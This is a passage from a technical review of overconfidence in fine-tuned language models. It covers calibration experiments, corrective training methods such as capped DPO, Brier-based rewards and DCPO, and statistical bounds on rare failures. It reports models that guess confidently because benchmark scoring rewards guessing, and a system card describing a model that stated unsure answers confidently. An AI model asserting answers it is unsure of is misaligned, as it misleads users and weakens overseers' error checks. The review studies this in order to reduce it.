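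Comparing successive training stages also can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because each stage uses different data and starts from the previous stage's model. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *Know When You're Wrong* by training copies of Qwen3-4B on the same data for 1,600 steps each. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt. For classification tasks, they measured confidence from the probabilities of the answer labels. For open questions, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and used the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

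| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

GRPO and DPO both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC, although the paper says both methods made confidence less reliable. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment doesn't test how a first round affects a calibrated model. The experiment does show that supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration on the tasks it covers.

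Xie and colleagues attribute this result to the loss that supervised fine-tuning minimises. The loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data. If three in ten similar examples have a given label, the best probability for that label is 0.3.

This argument gives reason to expect calibration only on questions that resemble the training examples. Fine-tuning on Tülu 3's general training mixture did not keep the model calibrated on trivia. Perhaps the mixture's example answers were mostly direct and correct, and the model learned to answer just as directly when it didn't know the fact. No experiment described here tests that explanation.

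### Rewards for guessing and for sounding sure

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) attributes persistent guessing to the way developers score models. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p, so guessing scores better on average than admitting ignorance whenever p is above zero. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who optimise for these scores will select for guessing.

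This argument explains why a model answers, but not why it gives the answer a high probability. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. It didn't hedge any of them, but checking whether the answers agreed would have flagged them.

The incentive follows from the scoring rule, but its effect on confidence is still conjecture. Testing that effect would require training two copies of a model on the same questions and penalising wrong answers for only one copy.

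Human raters may also prefer answers that sound sure, and a reward model trained on their choices can learn to score such answers higher. A 2025 study by Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often give higher scores to high-confidence answers whether or not they are correct. If an assertive wrong answer scores higher than a hedged one, reinforcement learning will make assertive answers more common.

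The bias in reward models thus has experimental support, but it is less clear how much this bias adds to the confident errors of a finished model. Huang and colleagues also blame a preference for assertive answers, but none of their experiments varies only the tone of the training answers. In Sahoo's short experiment, rewarding words of certainty did not significantly change ECE.

### Why the DPO gradient never reaches zero

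Preference optimisation could raise confidence even if the raters had no taste for assertive answers. For one training pair, let the margin Δ be the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss, the preferred answer's minus the other's. The loss for this pair is then −log σ(βΔ), which equals log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Its derivative with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta) = -\frac{\beta}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}}$$

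The derivative is negative for every finite Δ, so widening the margin always lowers the loss, though by less as the margin grows. With β = 0.1, the derivative is −0.05 at a margin of 0, −0.012 at 20 and −0.0007 at 50. Huang and colleagues infer that DPO pushes the first-token margin towards infinity and the entropy towards zero on facts the model doesn't know.

That conclusion goes beyond what the derivative shows. First, it assumes that every label points the same way. If a share q of raters prefers the first answer and the rest prefer the second, the derivative of the average loss becomes β(σ(βΔ) − q), which is zero at

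$$\Delta^{*} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

With β = 0.1 and 80% agreement, the best margin is 13.9, which is finite but makes the odds of the first answer over the second about a million times higher than in the reference model. If a data set has only one label per pair, disagreement can limit the margin only to the extent that the model treats similar pairs alike.

Second, Δ compares two whole answers, while confidence depends on the probability of the answer the model gives. Δ can therefore grow while the preferred answer becomes less probable. If two answers both start at a probability of 0.10 and fall to 0.05 and 0.0001, Δ rises from 0 to 6.2, although the preferred answer is half as likely as before. If both answers begin with the same word, Δ can also grow without any change in the first token's probability.

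Third, long or loosely constrained preference training can spread overconfidence to questions outside the training set, at least in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. Huang and colleagues trained this model on 3,000 preference pairs that had almost no overlap with their test questions. It made 1,615 confident errors before this training, 1,630 after one pass through the data and 2,409 after eight. A smaller β, which ties the model less tightly to the reference, also produced more of them. After one pass, the count was 1,595 with β = 0.20 and 1,701 with β = 0.05.

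The evidence that a growing margin makes the remaining errors more confident is mixed. A version of DPO with a capped margin kept the number of confident errors between 1,480 and 1,612 over ten passes. But a training pair that reaches the cap stops changing the model, so the benefit could come from less training. With ordinary DPO, confident errors fell to 2,137 after the tenth pass even though the first-token margin was still rising.

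The result of changing the preference data does not fit the theory. On UltraFeedback, a set of answers to general instructions, the margin on the training pairs peaked at 36.7, and the model made 1,630 confident errors on the test questions. On HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of rated dialogues, the margin peaked at only 9.0, but the model made 1,718 confident errors. Qwen3-8B is also an exception, because its first-token entropy was high before DPO, so by the paper's reasoning its margin should have grown strongly, but it showed no runaway growth.

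### Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards

The last stage of Tülu 3's training raised confident errors by 37%, even though a program assigned the rewards and did not favor assertive answers. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) measured confidence during this kind of training in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*. They trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each problem. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001.

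Accuracy improved too, but not enough to justify the added confidence. Ma and colleagues use a version of ECE that counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and it rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They define token confidence as the product of all token probabilities, which would be close to zero for a long solution, so the averages they report were probably computed from a stated or length-adjusted score. The direction of the change is well supported for this model, but the values aren't comparable with sequence confidence in other studies.

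A reward based only on whether the answer is right favours putting all the probability on one answer, even when the model is unsure. Suppose three answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 of being right, given the available evidence. A model that samples them in those proportions gets an average reward of 0.40² + 0.35² + 0.25² = 0.345. If it always gives the first answer, it gets 0.40, the highest average possible, even though that answer is wrong 60% of the time.

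Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that, without a term to preserve entropy, every best solution puts all the probability on a single correct output, but their proof shows only that such a solution is among the best. If several outputs are correct, any division of the probability among them earns the full reward, so the reward allows the model to collapse onto one output but doesn't require it.

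GRPO may also leave confident errors uncorrected. It samples a group of attempts at one prompt and gives each attempt the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $r_i$ is the attempt's reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If every attempt is wrong, all the rewards equal the mean, and the group provides no signal. When a model finds the right answer in 30% of its attempts, a group of eight contains at least one right answer 94% of the time. When it finds the right answer in 1% of attempts, only 8% of groups do. Training would then correct hesitant errors much faster than confident ones, which is the pattern that the selection argument needs. This follows from the formula, but none of these studies measures how often it happens.

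### Where in the network the confidence appears

Huang and colleagues also looked for where in the network the model settles on a wrong answer. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and normally only the last layer's output is converted into token probabilities. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers to show which token would rank highest at each one. In the 32-layer Mistral-7B, the first-token margin stayed near zero through layer 26, then rose above 4 within about three layers.

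This locates the confidence in the last layers but doesn't show that fine-tuning put it there. The researchers looked only at answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95, which nearly guarantees a wide final margin. Confident errors also settled late in the base model, at layer 27.9 on average, compared with 28.4 in the fine-tuned model. Correct answers followed almost the same path, settling at about layer 27 in both models. The lens is also less reliable in the middle of the network, because the model learned the conversion step only for the last layer.

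The rank of the correct answer better indicates what kind of error the model makes. Among confident errors on PopQA, which has many obscure subjects, the median rank of the correct answer's first token was 42 in Mistral-7B and 16 in Qwen3-8B. On TriviaQA, the median ranks were 6 and 5, respectively, and the correct token was among the top two in about a quarter to a third of confident errors. Many confident errors about well-known subjects are therefore near misses, while on obscure subjects the model often confidently gives a wrong answer because it may never have learned the right one.

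### Answers presented as the model's own

Stated confidence can rise for a reason that doesn't involve the answer's probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked fine-tuned models how likely a proposed answer to a question was to be correct. In one version of the prompt, the answer appeared in the model's earlier message, and in the other, the user supplied it. They tried all four options for each MMLU question, so the model's "own" answer was often one it would not have chosen.

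All six open models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the user supplied it. The average difference was 0.158 for the probability of "true", 0.181 for a stated percentage and 0.268 for a verbal scale from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same effect, with differences of 0.076, 0.112 and 0.222. Only one of the four options could be right, but the open models' confidence in them added up to between 198% and 315% on average when the answers appeared as their own, and between 135% and 243% when the user supplied them.

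The effect has good experimental support, since it also appeared in mathematics and in open-ended questions. Part of it may come from wording, because the percentage prompt asked about "your answer" in one version and "the answer" in the other. The effect can't explain the rise in sequence confidence, which the model's token probabilities determine before anyone asks for an assessment. The experiment also doesn't show what fine-tuning changed, because it included no base models. Still, a tester who relies on stated confidence can use the effect as a simple correction. When the researchers presented the model's answer as the user's, average ECE on MMLU fell by 0.098 to 0.261, depending on how they asked for confidence.

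## Training a model so that its confidence tracks its errors

Developers can correct overconfidence by rescaling a model's scores, by blending its weights with those of the base model, or by training it again. Rescaling takes almost no compute, while further reinforcement learning takes the most. Most studies judge the result by expected calibration error (ECE), which can fall even when the same errors remain among the most confident answers. Developers also need to know how many errors remain among the accepted answers, and whether the correction still works on unfamiliar inputs.

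### Rescaling the scores

Temperature scaling divides the model's logits $z_i$ by a constant τ before converting them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A τ above 1 spreads the probability more evenly, and a τ below 1 concentrates it. The developer chooses the τ that maximizes the average log-probability of the right answers in a labelled set. Changing τ doesn't affect the weights or the most probable answer.

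This works well when the calibration data resembles the test questions. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested it on multiple-choice questions with four preference-tuned models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the calibration data came from the same collection as the test, the final ECE was between 0.022 and 0.059. When the data came from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, ECE fell from 0.112 to 0.061 for OLMo 2 and from 0.335 to 0.274 for Mistral-7B, but rose from 0.178 to 0.251 for a Llama-3.1 model and from 0.058 to 0.095 for Vicuna-7B.

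Rescaling a single confidence score can't separate errors from successes. For a score c, the adjusted score is

$$c' = \sigma\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\log\frac{c}{1-c}\right)$$

which always increases with c. Every pair of outputs therefore keeps its order, and AUROC doesn't change. With τ = 2, a score of 0.9999 becomes 0.99 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. An acceptance threshold of 0.95 now lets fewer errors through, but raising the threshold on the original scores to 0.997 would have accepted exactly the same outputs.

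Applying the temperature to all the logits can change how answers to different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model gives its top option 0.62 on one question and splits the rest evenly among three others. On another question, it gives the top two options 0.60 and 0.40. With τ = 2, the top probabilities become 0.42 and 0.55, so the order reverses. The method doesn't ensure that such reversals move errors down the ranking.

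More flexible adjustments don't guarantee a better ranking either. Ma and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict errors from the token statistics of Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning. Its AUROC averaged 0.575 over five mathematics tests, compared with 0.749 for the token probabilities.

A calibration set of ordinary size may also contain no rare failures. When every top answer in the set is right, the fit keeps improving as the temperature τ approaches zero, which pushes all confidence towards 1. Temperature scaling therefore suits cases where the developer has labelled data from the intended use with enough errors in it, and the model's scores already rank those errors low.

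### Merging the base and tuned weights

Merging produces a model partway between the base model and its fine-tuned version. In its simplest form, each weight is an average:

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}$$

Hu and colleagues mostly used a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights instead of a straight line. Neither version needs training or labelled examples, but the developer must have both checkpoints and choose λ.

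The table shows their results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3. IFEval measures how often a model follows checkable instructions, such as a minimum length. ToxiGen tests whether a model avoids toxic output, and higher scores mean safer output.

| λ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
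| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 86.4 |

Blending the two models' weights equally halves ECE and gives higher accuracy than either model alone. It also roughly halves ECE on GPQA and on BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, so merging appears to transfer better than a fitted temperature. But the blended model loses much of its instruction-following ability. A blend with 90% tuned weights keeps nearly all of that ability, but it loses 28 points on safety and improves calibration only modestly.

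The safety results are a serious objection to merging for anyone who fine-tuned the model to obey rules, because merging can bring back the failures that fine-tuning removed. Hu and colleagues argue that no merged model is less safe than the public base model. Their results for Qwen2.5-7B contradict this, since its nine merged models scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen and the base model scored 60.3.

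The study reports neither AUROC nor the number of confident errors, so it doesn't show whether merging improves the ranking or just lowers all the confidence scores. Merging is a reasonable choice for knowledge questions where a few lapses in compliance do little harm, but a poor one for a model that must follow a safety rule.

### Supervised tuning after reinforcement learning

A short round of supervised fine-tuning takes more compute than merging, but it can change the ranking of outputs. In Xie and colleagues' comparison on Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning gave the best AUROC (0.879) and ECE (0.034). DPO had the lowest AUROC (0.785), but the rejected answer in its training pairs for mathematics and trivia was an empty string, so the model couldn't learn from those pairs to tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one.

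For some of the supervised training examples, those in mathematics and trivia, the researchers sampled answers from Qwen3-4B itself and kept the correct ones. This method, called self-distillation, avoids unfamiliar solutions, which can disrupt the model's own way of reasoning. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1% after training on the dataset's original solutions but rose to 94.6% after training on the model's own.

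The researchers also trained the model to judge a mixture of its own right and wrong answers with "Yes" or "No". The confidence score for open questions comes from these judgements, so this training improved the model's assessment of its answers. They don't report whether the sequence confidence of those answers also improved.

The number of confident errors fell, as did the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Xie and colleagues sorted the answers to each task into ten equal groups by confidence and reported each group's accuracy. The table shows error rates calculated from those figures for the most confident answers on TriviaQA, without retrieved documents, and on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test.

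| Qwen3-4B | TriviaQA, top 20% | TriviaQA, top 50% | HellaSwag, top 20% | HellaSwag, top 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.2% | 19.8% | 2.3% | 5.6% |
| Supervised tuning | 3.3% | 14.2% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| GRPO | 5.5% | 15.2% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
| DPO | 10.8% | 16.9% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

On TriviaQA, overall accuracy fell from 54.2% to 52.5% after supervised tuning, so the lower error rates there must come from a better ranking. On HellaSwag, accuracy rose by 12 points, which explains part of the gain.

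The operator has to choose a new threshold after such training. On TriviaQA, the starting model's average confidence was above 0.95 in seven of the ten groups. After supervised tuning, even the most confident group averaged 0.938, so a system that kept a threshold of 0.95 would reject nearly everything. But training also makes the threshold more useful for controlling what the model does. When Xie and colleagues had the trained model look up documents whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, raising that threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the lookup rate from 1.6% to 83.5%. With the starting model, the rate rose only from 25% to 31%.

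Supervised tuning is the best-supported choice when the developer has labelled examples of the intended task. Its value on other tasks is uncertain because the training and test questions came from the same benchmarks. Xie and colleagues also warn that the scores may be unreliable on unfamiliar queries.

Jin and colleagues designed a training method, CALM, to keep working when the questions change. It gives each token in the vocabulary an adjustable scale and shift. The model's weights are trained to predict the right answers with these adjustments applied, while the scales and shifts are trained to spread out the model's probabilities on separate, unlabeled inputs. ECE on the multiple-choice questions fell in all four models after training on Alpaca, for example from 0.178 to 0.105 for Llama-3.1 and from 0.335 to 0.082 for Mistral-7B.

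Mistral-7B's improvement came with a drop in accuracy from 59.8% to 51.6%, and the results for both models varied considerably between training runs. In a second test, Jin and colleagues trained on PopQA, tested on TriviaQA and measured confidence by agreement among repeated answers. The average calibration error fell only from 0.085 to 0.067. They report no AUROC or counts of confident errors for CALM, so the evidence that it carries over to new questions is limited to average calibration error.

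### Capping the DPO margin

A developer can also change the preference stage itself. Since the ordinary DPO loss always rewards a wider margin Δ between the preferred answer and the other one, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on it:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\bigl(\min(\beta\Delta,\,M)\bigr)\right],\qquad M = M_0\exp\left(-\gamma\,\frac{H_{\text{ref}}}{\log|V|}\right)$$

$H_{\text{ref}}$ is the entropy of the reference model's predictions and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. With the paper's settings, $M_0 = 3.8$ and γ = 1, the ceiling is 3.8 if the reference model gives one token all the probability and 1.4 if it gives every token the same probability. Once a training pair reaches its ceiling, it no longer changes the model.

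The cap has little effect in a short training run. By the time βΔ reaches 3.8, the ordinary gradient has shrunk to about 4% of its initial size. After one pass through the preference data, the cap reduced the confident errors of Mistral-7B by 2.4%, from 1,630 to 1,591. After eight passes, it reduced them by 35.3%, from 2,409 to 1,559.

The larger figure comes from comparing the capped model with an overtrained one. Ordinary DPO also lowered accuracy from 47.6% to 43.8% over those eight passes, so a developer who monitored accuracy would have stopped much earlier. The capped model after eight passes makes only 4.4% fewer confident errors than ordinary DPO after a single pass, at the same accuracy. Its number of confident errors is also barely below the 1,615 it made before any of this training.

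This experiment also shows why ECE is a poor guide to confident errors. Between the first and eighth passes, the capped model's confident errors fell from 1,591 to 1,559, but its ECE rose from 0.279 to 0.332.

The effect extends to questions outside the preference data, but it varies between models. A single capped pass reduced confident errors from 1,180 to 1,118 in a supervised version of Mistral-7B. In a supervised version of LLaMA-3-8B, they fell from 102 to 91, a difference that chance could explain. The cap didn't help in Qwen3-8B. The inconsistent counts elsewhere in this preprint are another reason for caution. The cap is worth trying when a developer needs many passes of DPO, but stopping earlier is simpler.

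### Penalties for wrong answers

A penalty for wrong answers can remove the incentive to guess. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost k points. A model with probability p of being right expects p − k(1 − p) points from answering, which is above zero only if p > k/(1 + k). To put the break-even point at a chosen confidence t, the developer sets

$$k = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

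At t = 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point, and at t = 0.9, it costs 9. With the nine-point penalty, a model that is 80% likely to be right loses 1 point on average by answering, while a model that is 95% likely to be right gains half a point. Kalai and colleagues derive this penalty and propose that benchmarks state t in their instructions. (For t = 0.75, their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

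When the threshold t is stated, one model can do well at every t by answering whenever its chance of being right is above t. Without a stated penalty, a model that abstains often does better under one scoring rule, and a model that rarely abstains does better under another.

The easiest way to use penalties is to describe them in the prompt. *I-CALM* (2026) studies this approach with models that the user can't retrain. The approach can work only to the extent that the model can already tell its doubtful answers from its reliable ones.

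When the penalty is used as a reward in reinforcement learning, GRPO can cancel the effect of its size, because it standardises the rewards within each group. If a group has seven right answers and one wrong one, the wrong one gets a weight of −2.65 whether the penalty is 1 point or 9. The size matters only when the group has at least three different rewards, for example from right answers, wrong answers and an "I don't know".

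*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) likewise finds that reward size gives the model little direct signal about which confidence target applies. It adds a training schedule to strengthen that signal and reports that a single model can learn to adjust its behavior to the stated target.

Penalties can turn some confident errors into refusals, but they don't correct the probabilities of the remaining answers. A nine-point penalty also does little about rare failures if the model can't distinguish the inputs that cause them. If it rates every input as 99.99% safe, it will always answer at that penalty. A penalty above 9,999 points, which corresponds to a confidence target above 0.9999, would make it refuse everything. Penalties suit tasks on which the model's confidence is at least somewhat lower when it is likely to be wrong, and the user can accept a refusal.

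### Rewards built on the Brier score

With a different reward, the model can learn to state a probability instead of only choosing whether to answer. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced such a reward, called RLCR, for a model that gives an answer together with a stated confidence q between 0 and 1:

$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong one costs 1. A wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.5 costs only 0.25. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

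$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best confidence to state is therefore p. A model that states p has an expected score of p², which is highest when it gives the answer most likely to be right.

A logarithmic penalty would also reward honest confidence, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that it can reward a deliberately wrong answer more than the model's best answer. For example, suppose the best answer has a 30% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and states 30% confidence, its expected reward is −0.31 with a logarithmic penalty and 0.09 with the squared penalty of the Brier reward. A nonsense answer with a stated confidence of zero gets 0 in both cases, so it beats the best answer only under the logarithmic penalty.

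The squared term gives only a weak incentive near certainty, where rare failures lie. If a model is right 99.99% of the time, stating 99% instead of its true accuracy lowers its average reward by about 0.0001 points, and claiming certainty lowers it by far less. The incentive is much stronger on an input where the model usually fails. At p = 0.1, claiming certainty lowers the average reward by 0.81 points. Training with this reward could therefore help with failures that are rare across inputs, if the training set includes some of the inputs that cause them.

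Ma and colleagues compared RLCR with ordinary GRPO on Qwen3-8B. Across five mathematics tests, the ECE of stated confidence was 0.372 after GRPO and 0.139 after RLCR. The AUROC was 0.532 after GRPO, barely better than chance, and 0.753 after RLCR, so confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better. But accuracy was lower with RLCR than with GRPO on AIME24 (32.8% against 40.0%) and on a set of programming problems (26.7% against 32.0%).

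*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the Brier reward by asking for a second confidence, about the reasoning that led to the answer. Another variant trains the probabilities of the answer options directly. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes a scheme in which the model samples option a with probability $p_a$ and receives $c_a - p_a$, where $c_a$ is 1 if the option is right and 0 otherwise. The average update is

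$$\sum_a p_a\,(c_a-p_a)\,\nabla\log p_a = \sum_a (c_a-p_a)\,\nabla p_a = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\sum_a (c_a-p_a)^2$$

which is half the step that would reduce the Brier score directly. A right answer given with a probability of 0.9 earns only 0.1, while a wrong one costs 0.9. The paper recommends this kind of reinforcement learning only when the developer learns whether the chosen option was right and nothing about the others.

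### Separate rewards for the answer and the confidence

Ma and colleagues attribute RLCR's loss of accuracy to a conflict between its two goals, accuracy and calibration. When an overconfident model tends to be more confident in its right answers, an update that makes right answers more common also raises its average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it. A single reward for the whole output mixes the two goals.

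Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) separates training for accuracy from training for calibration. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The reward for the tokens before the marker depends only on whether the answer is right, and the reward for those after it depends only on the accuracy of the stated confidence. For each attempt, the target confidence is a weighted average of the share of right answers in its group of attempts and the attempt's own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). The confidence reward is the negative of the gap between the stated confidence and this target.

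Separate rewards also fix a weakness of ordinary GRPO, which gives no training signal when all eight attempts at a problem are wrong. The answer tokens still receive no signal in this case, but the confidence tokens do, because a wrong attempt with 60% stated confidence gets a higher reward than one with 95%. The confidence signal disappears only if the stated confidence is the same in all eight attempts.

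The table gives averages over the five mathematics tests.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | ECE, overconfident bins only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, stated confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 | 0.126 |
| DCPO without separate rewards | 57.3% | 0.258 | 0.247 |

DCPO's main gain over RLCR is in accuracy, since their calibration errors are nearly equal. DCPO matches the 60.4% that GRPO reached in the runs that took confidence from token probabilities. The last row is good evidence that the separation itself helps, because recombining the rewards lost most of the accuracy gain and doubled ECE. DCPO also ranked answers better than RLCR, with an AUROC of 0.861 against 0.782 on MATH-500 and 0.951 against 0.621 on AIME25.

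The theory behind the method is less secure, because the proof that the model will learn honest confidence assumes a scoring rule like the Brier score, while the actual reward uses the absolute gap. Suppose six of eight attempts are right and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.875 for a right attempt and 0.375 for a wrong one. If the model can't tell which attempts are right, it gets the best average reward by giving a confidence of 0.875, although only 75% of them are right. The good results suggest that this bias is tolerable in practice, but a developer could avoid it by squaring the gap.

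DCPO is the strongest option here for anyone already using reinforcement learning who needs to preserve accuracy. Its lower overconfidence and higher AUROC suggest fewer confident errors, although Ma and colleagues don't count the errors above a confidence threshold. They trained and tested within the same field, either mathematics or code, so there is no evidence yet on whether the stated confidence remains reliable in a different field.

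## What a test with few or no failures can establish

Training can make a model less confident in its errors, but an operator also needs to know how often the errors occur. When failures are rare, tests usually show none, and many failure rates could produce that result.

### The bound after zero failures

If a model fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

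$$(1-p_U)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_U = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation holds because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. If the true failure rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such tests would show at least one failure.

After 2,000 clean trials, the bound is 0.15%. The service with a million requests a day could therefore have up to 1,500 failures a day, 15 times the 100 in the running example. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a bound of 1 in 10,000 requires 29,956 clean trials and a bound of 1 in 100,000 requires 299,572. The largest of the eight public test suites in that paper has 2,100 prompts.

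The probability that the true rate is below the bound also depends on what the tester knew beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%. Kaur measures how far a clean result, one with no failures, should shift the odds between two candidate rates. If the candidates are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, a test of 2,000 prompts comes out clean 82% of the time at the higher rate and 98% of the time at the lower one, so a clean result raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of only 1.2. If the candidates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean test of 520 prompts raises the odds of the lower rate by a factor of about 14.

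### Intervals for small counts

When a test finds k failures, the exact (Clopper–Pearson) interval has two limits. At the lower limit, k or more failures would occur 2.5% of the time, and at the upper limit, k or fewer would:

$$\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{n-i}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}p_U^{\,i}(1-p_U)^{n-i}=0.025$$

The table applies this to a test of 2,000 trials.

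| Failures found | Observed rate | 95% interval | Failures per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 to 0.18% | 0 to 1,800 |
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.001% to 0.28% | 13 to 2,800 |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.012% to 0.36% | 120 to 3,600 |
| 5 | 0.25% | 0.08% to 0.58% | 810 to 5,800 |

The upper limit for zero failures is 0.18% here, rather than the one-sided 0.15%, because a two-sided interval reserves half of the 5% error probability for the lower limit. The limit also depends on the confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives an upper limit of 0.8% for zero failures in 300 trials at 90% confidence. At 95%, the one-sided limit is 1.0%.

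*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) compares such intervals with a stated tolerance. A promise counts as kept if the whole interval lies at or below the tolerance, broken if the whole interval lies above it, and undetermined otherwise. With a tolerance of 1 in 10,000, a test of 2,000 cases is too small to show that the model keeps its promise. Zero or one failure leaves the result undetermined, and two or more show that the promise is broken.

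### Comparing two checkpoints

Two checkpoints that both show zero failures in the same number of trials have the same interval, so the test can't rank them. Suppose fine-tuning cuts a failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000. With 2,000 trials each, both checkpoints show zero failures in 80% of such comparisons. With 100,000 trials each, the expected counts are 10 and 1. If the two rates were equal, a split at least that uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

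Tests of practical size often find no failures even when the model can fail. Reichherzer and colleagues took 49 combinations of model and coding task in which a direct count over many runs had found failures. In 1,024 runs of each combination, 30 of the 49 showed none.

When failures are few, even a large difference between two failure rates can be due to chance. In *PresenceBench* (2026), a test of how language models adapt to a user's state, one setup failed a safety check in 6 of 72 cases and another in 1 of 72. The first rate is six times the second, but Fisher's exact test, which compares two small counts, gives p = 0.116, so chance could explain the difference.

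### When the grader makes mistakes

The bound so far assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it catches only a share s of them, it flags failures at the rate ps, and a clean test limits that product:

$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{ns}$$

With s = 0.6, 2,000 clean trials allow a failure rate of 0.25%, or 2,500 failures a day in the running example.

False alarms cause a different problem. If the grader wrongly flags a share f of good outputs, the total share that it flags is q = sp + f(1 − p), which gives

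$$p = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

Suppose the grader flags 0.1% of good outputs (f) and 90% of failures (s), and the true failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Among a million outputs, it flags about 9 failures and 1,000 good outputs. The number of false alarms can vary by about 60 in either direction by chance, so 9 real failures are too few to detect from the total. Subtracting the expected number of false alarms doesn't help unless the tester knows f extremely precisely. People can instead recheck every flagged output, which removes false alarms but can't recover the failures that the grader missed.

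Reichherzer and colleagues found such a case in a task that converts YAML files to JSON. The intended failure was an unsafe file loader, which a malicious file can exploit. They counted 5 failures in 50,000 runs of one checkpoint and 8 in 100,000 runs of a later one. On inspection, all 13 programs used the safe loader and had failed the security test only because they mishandled an error message. Both counts of unsafe loaders were therefore zero, and the upper bounds on their rate are 0.006% and 0.003%.

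Confident errors probably lower s. A person who reads a fluent, unhedged answer has less reason to check it. A language model used as a grader may have learned the same false fact from similar training text, and it may share many reward models' bias towards assertive answers. If a system sends only low-confidence outputs to the grader, s is zero for confident errors. Developers also can't rely on current models to hedge when they should. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety report published with that model, describes a surprising number of cases in which the model was unsure of an answer but gave it confidently. The size of the effect on s is still unknown and could vary widely between tasks.

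A tester can estimate s by planting known failures among the outputs and counting how many the grader flags. If it flags 45 of 50, the estimate is 0.9, with an exact 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.97. Using the lower limit raises the bound on the failure rate after 2,000 clean trials from 0.15% to 0.19%, and the combined claim holds with at least 92.5% confidence. The planted failures have to be as fluent and assertive as the real ones, or the estimate of s will be too high.

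Kaur recommends a similar check on the whole test, running it on a model known to have the failure. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often their tests expose them.

Double grading needs no planted failures. Two graders mark the same outputs separately. If grader A finds a failures, grader B finds b and both find m of the same ones, then

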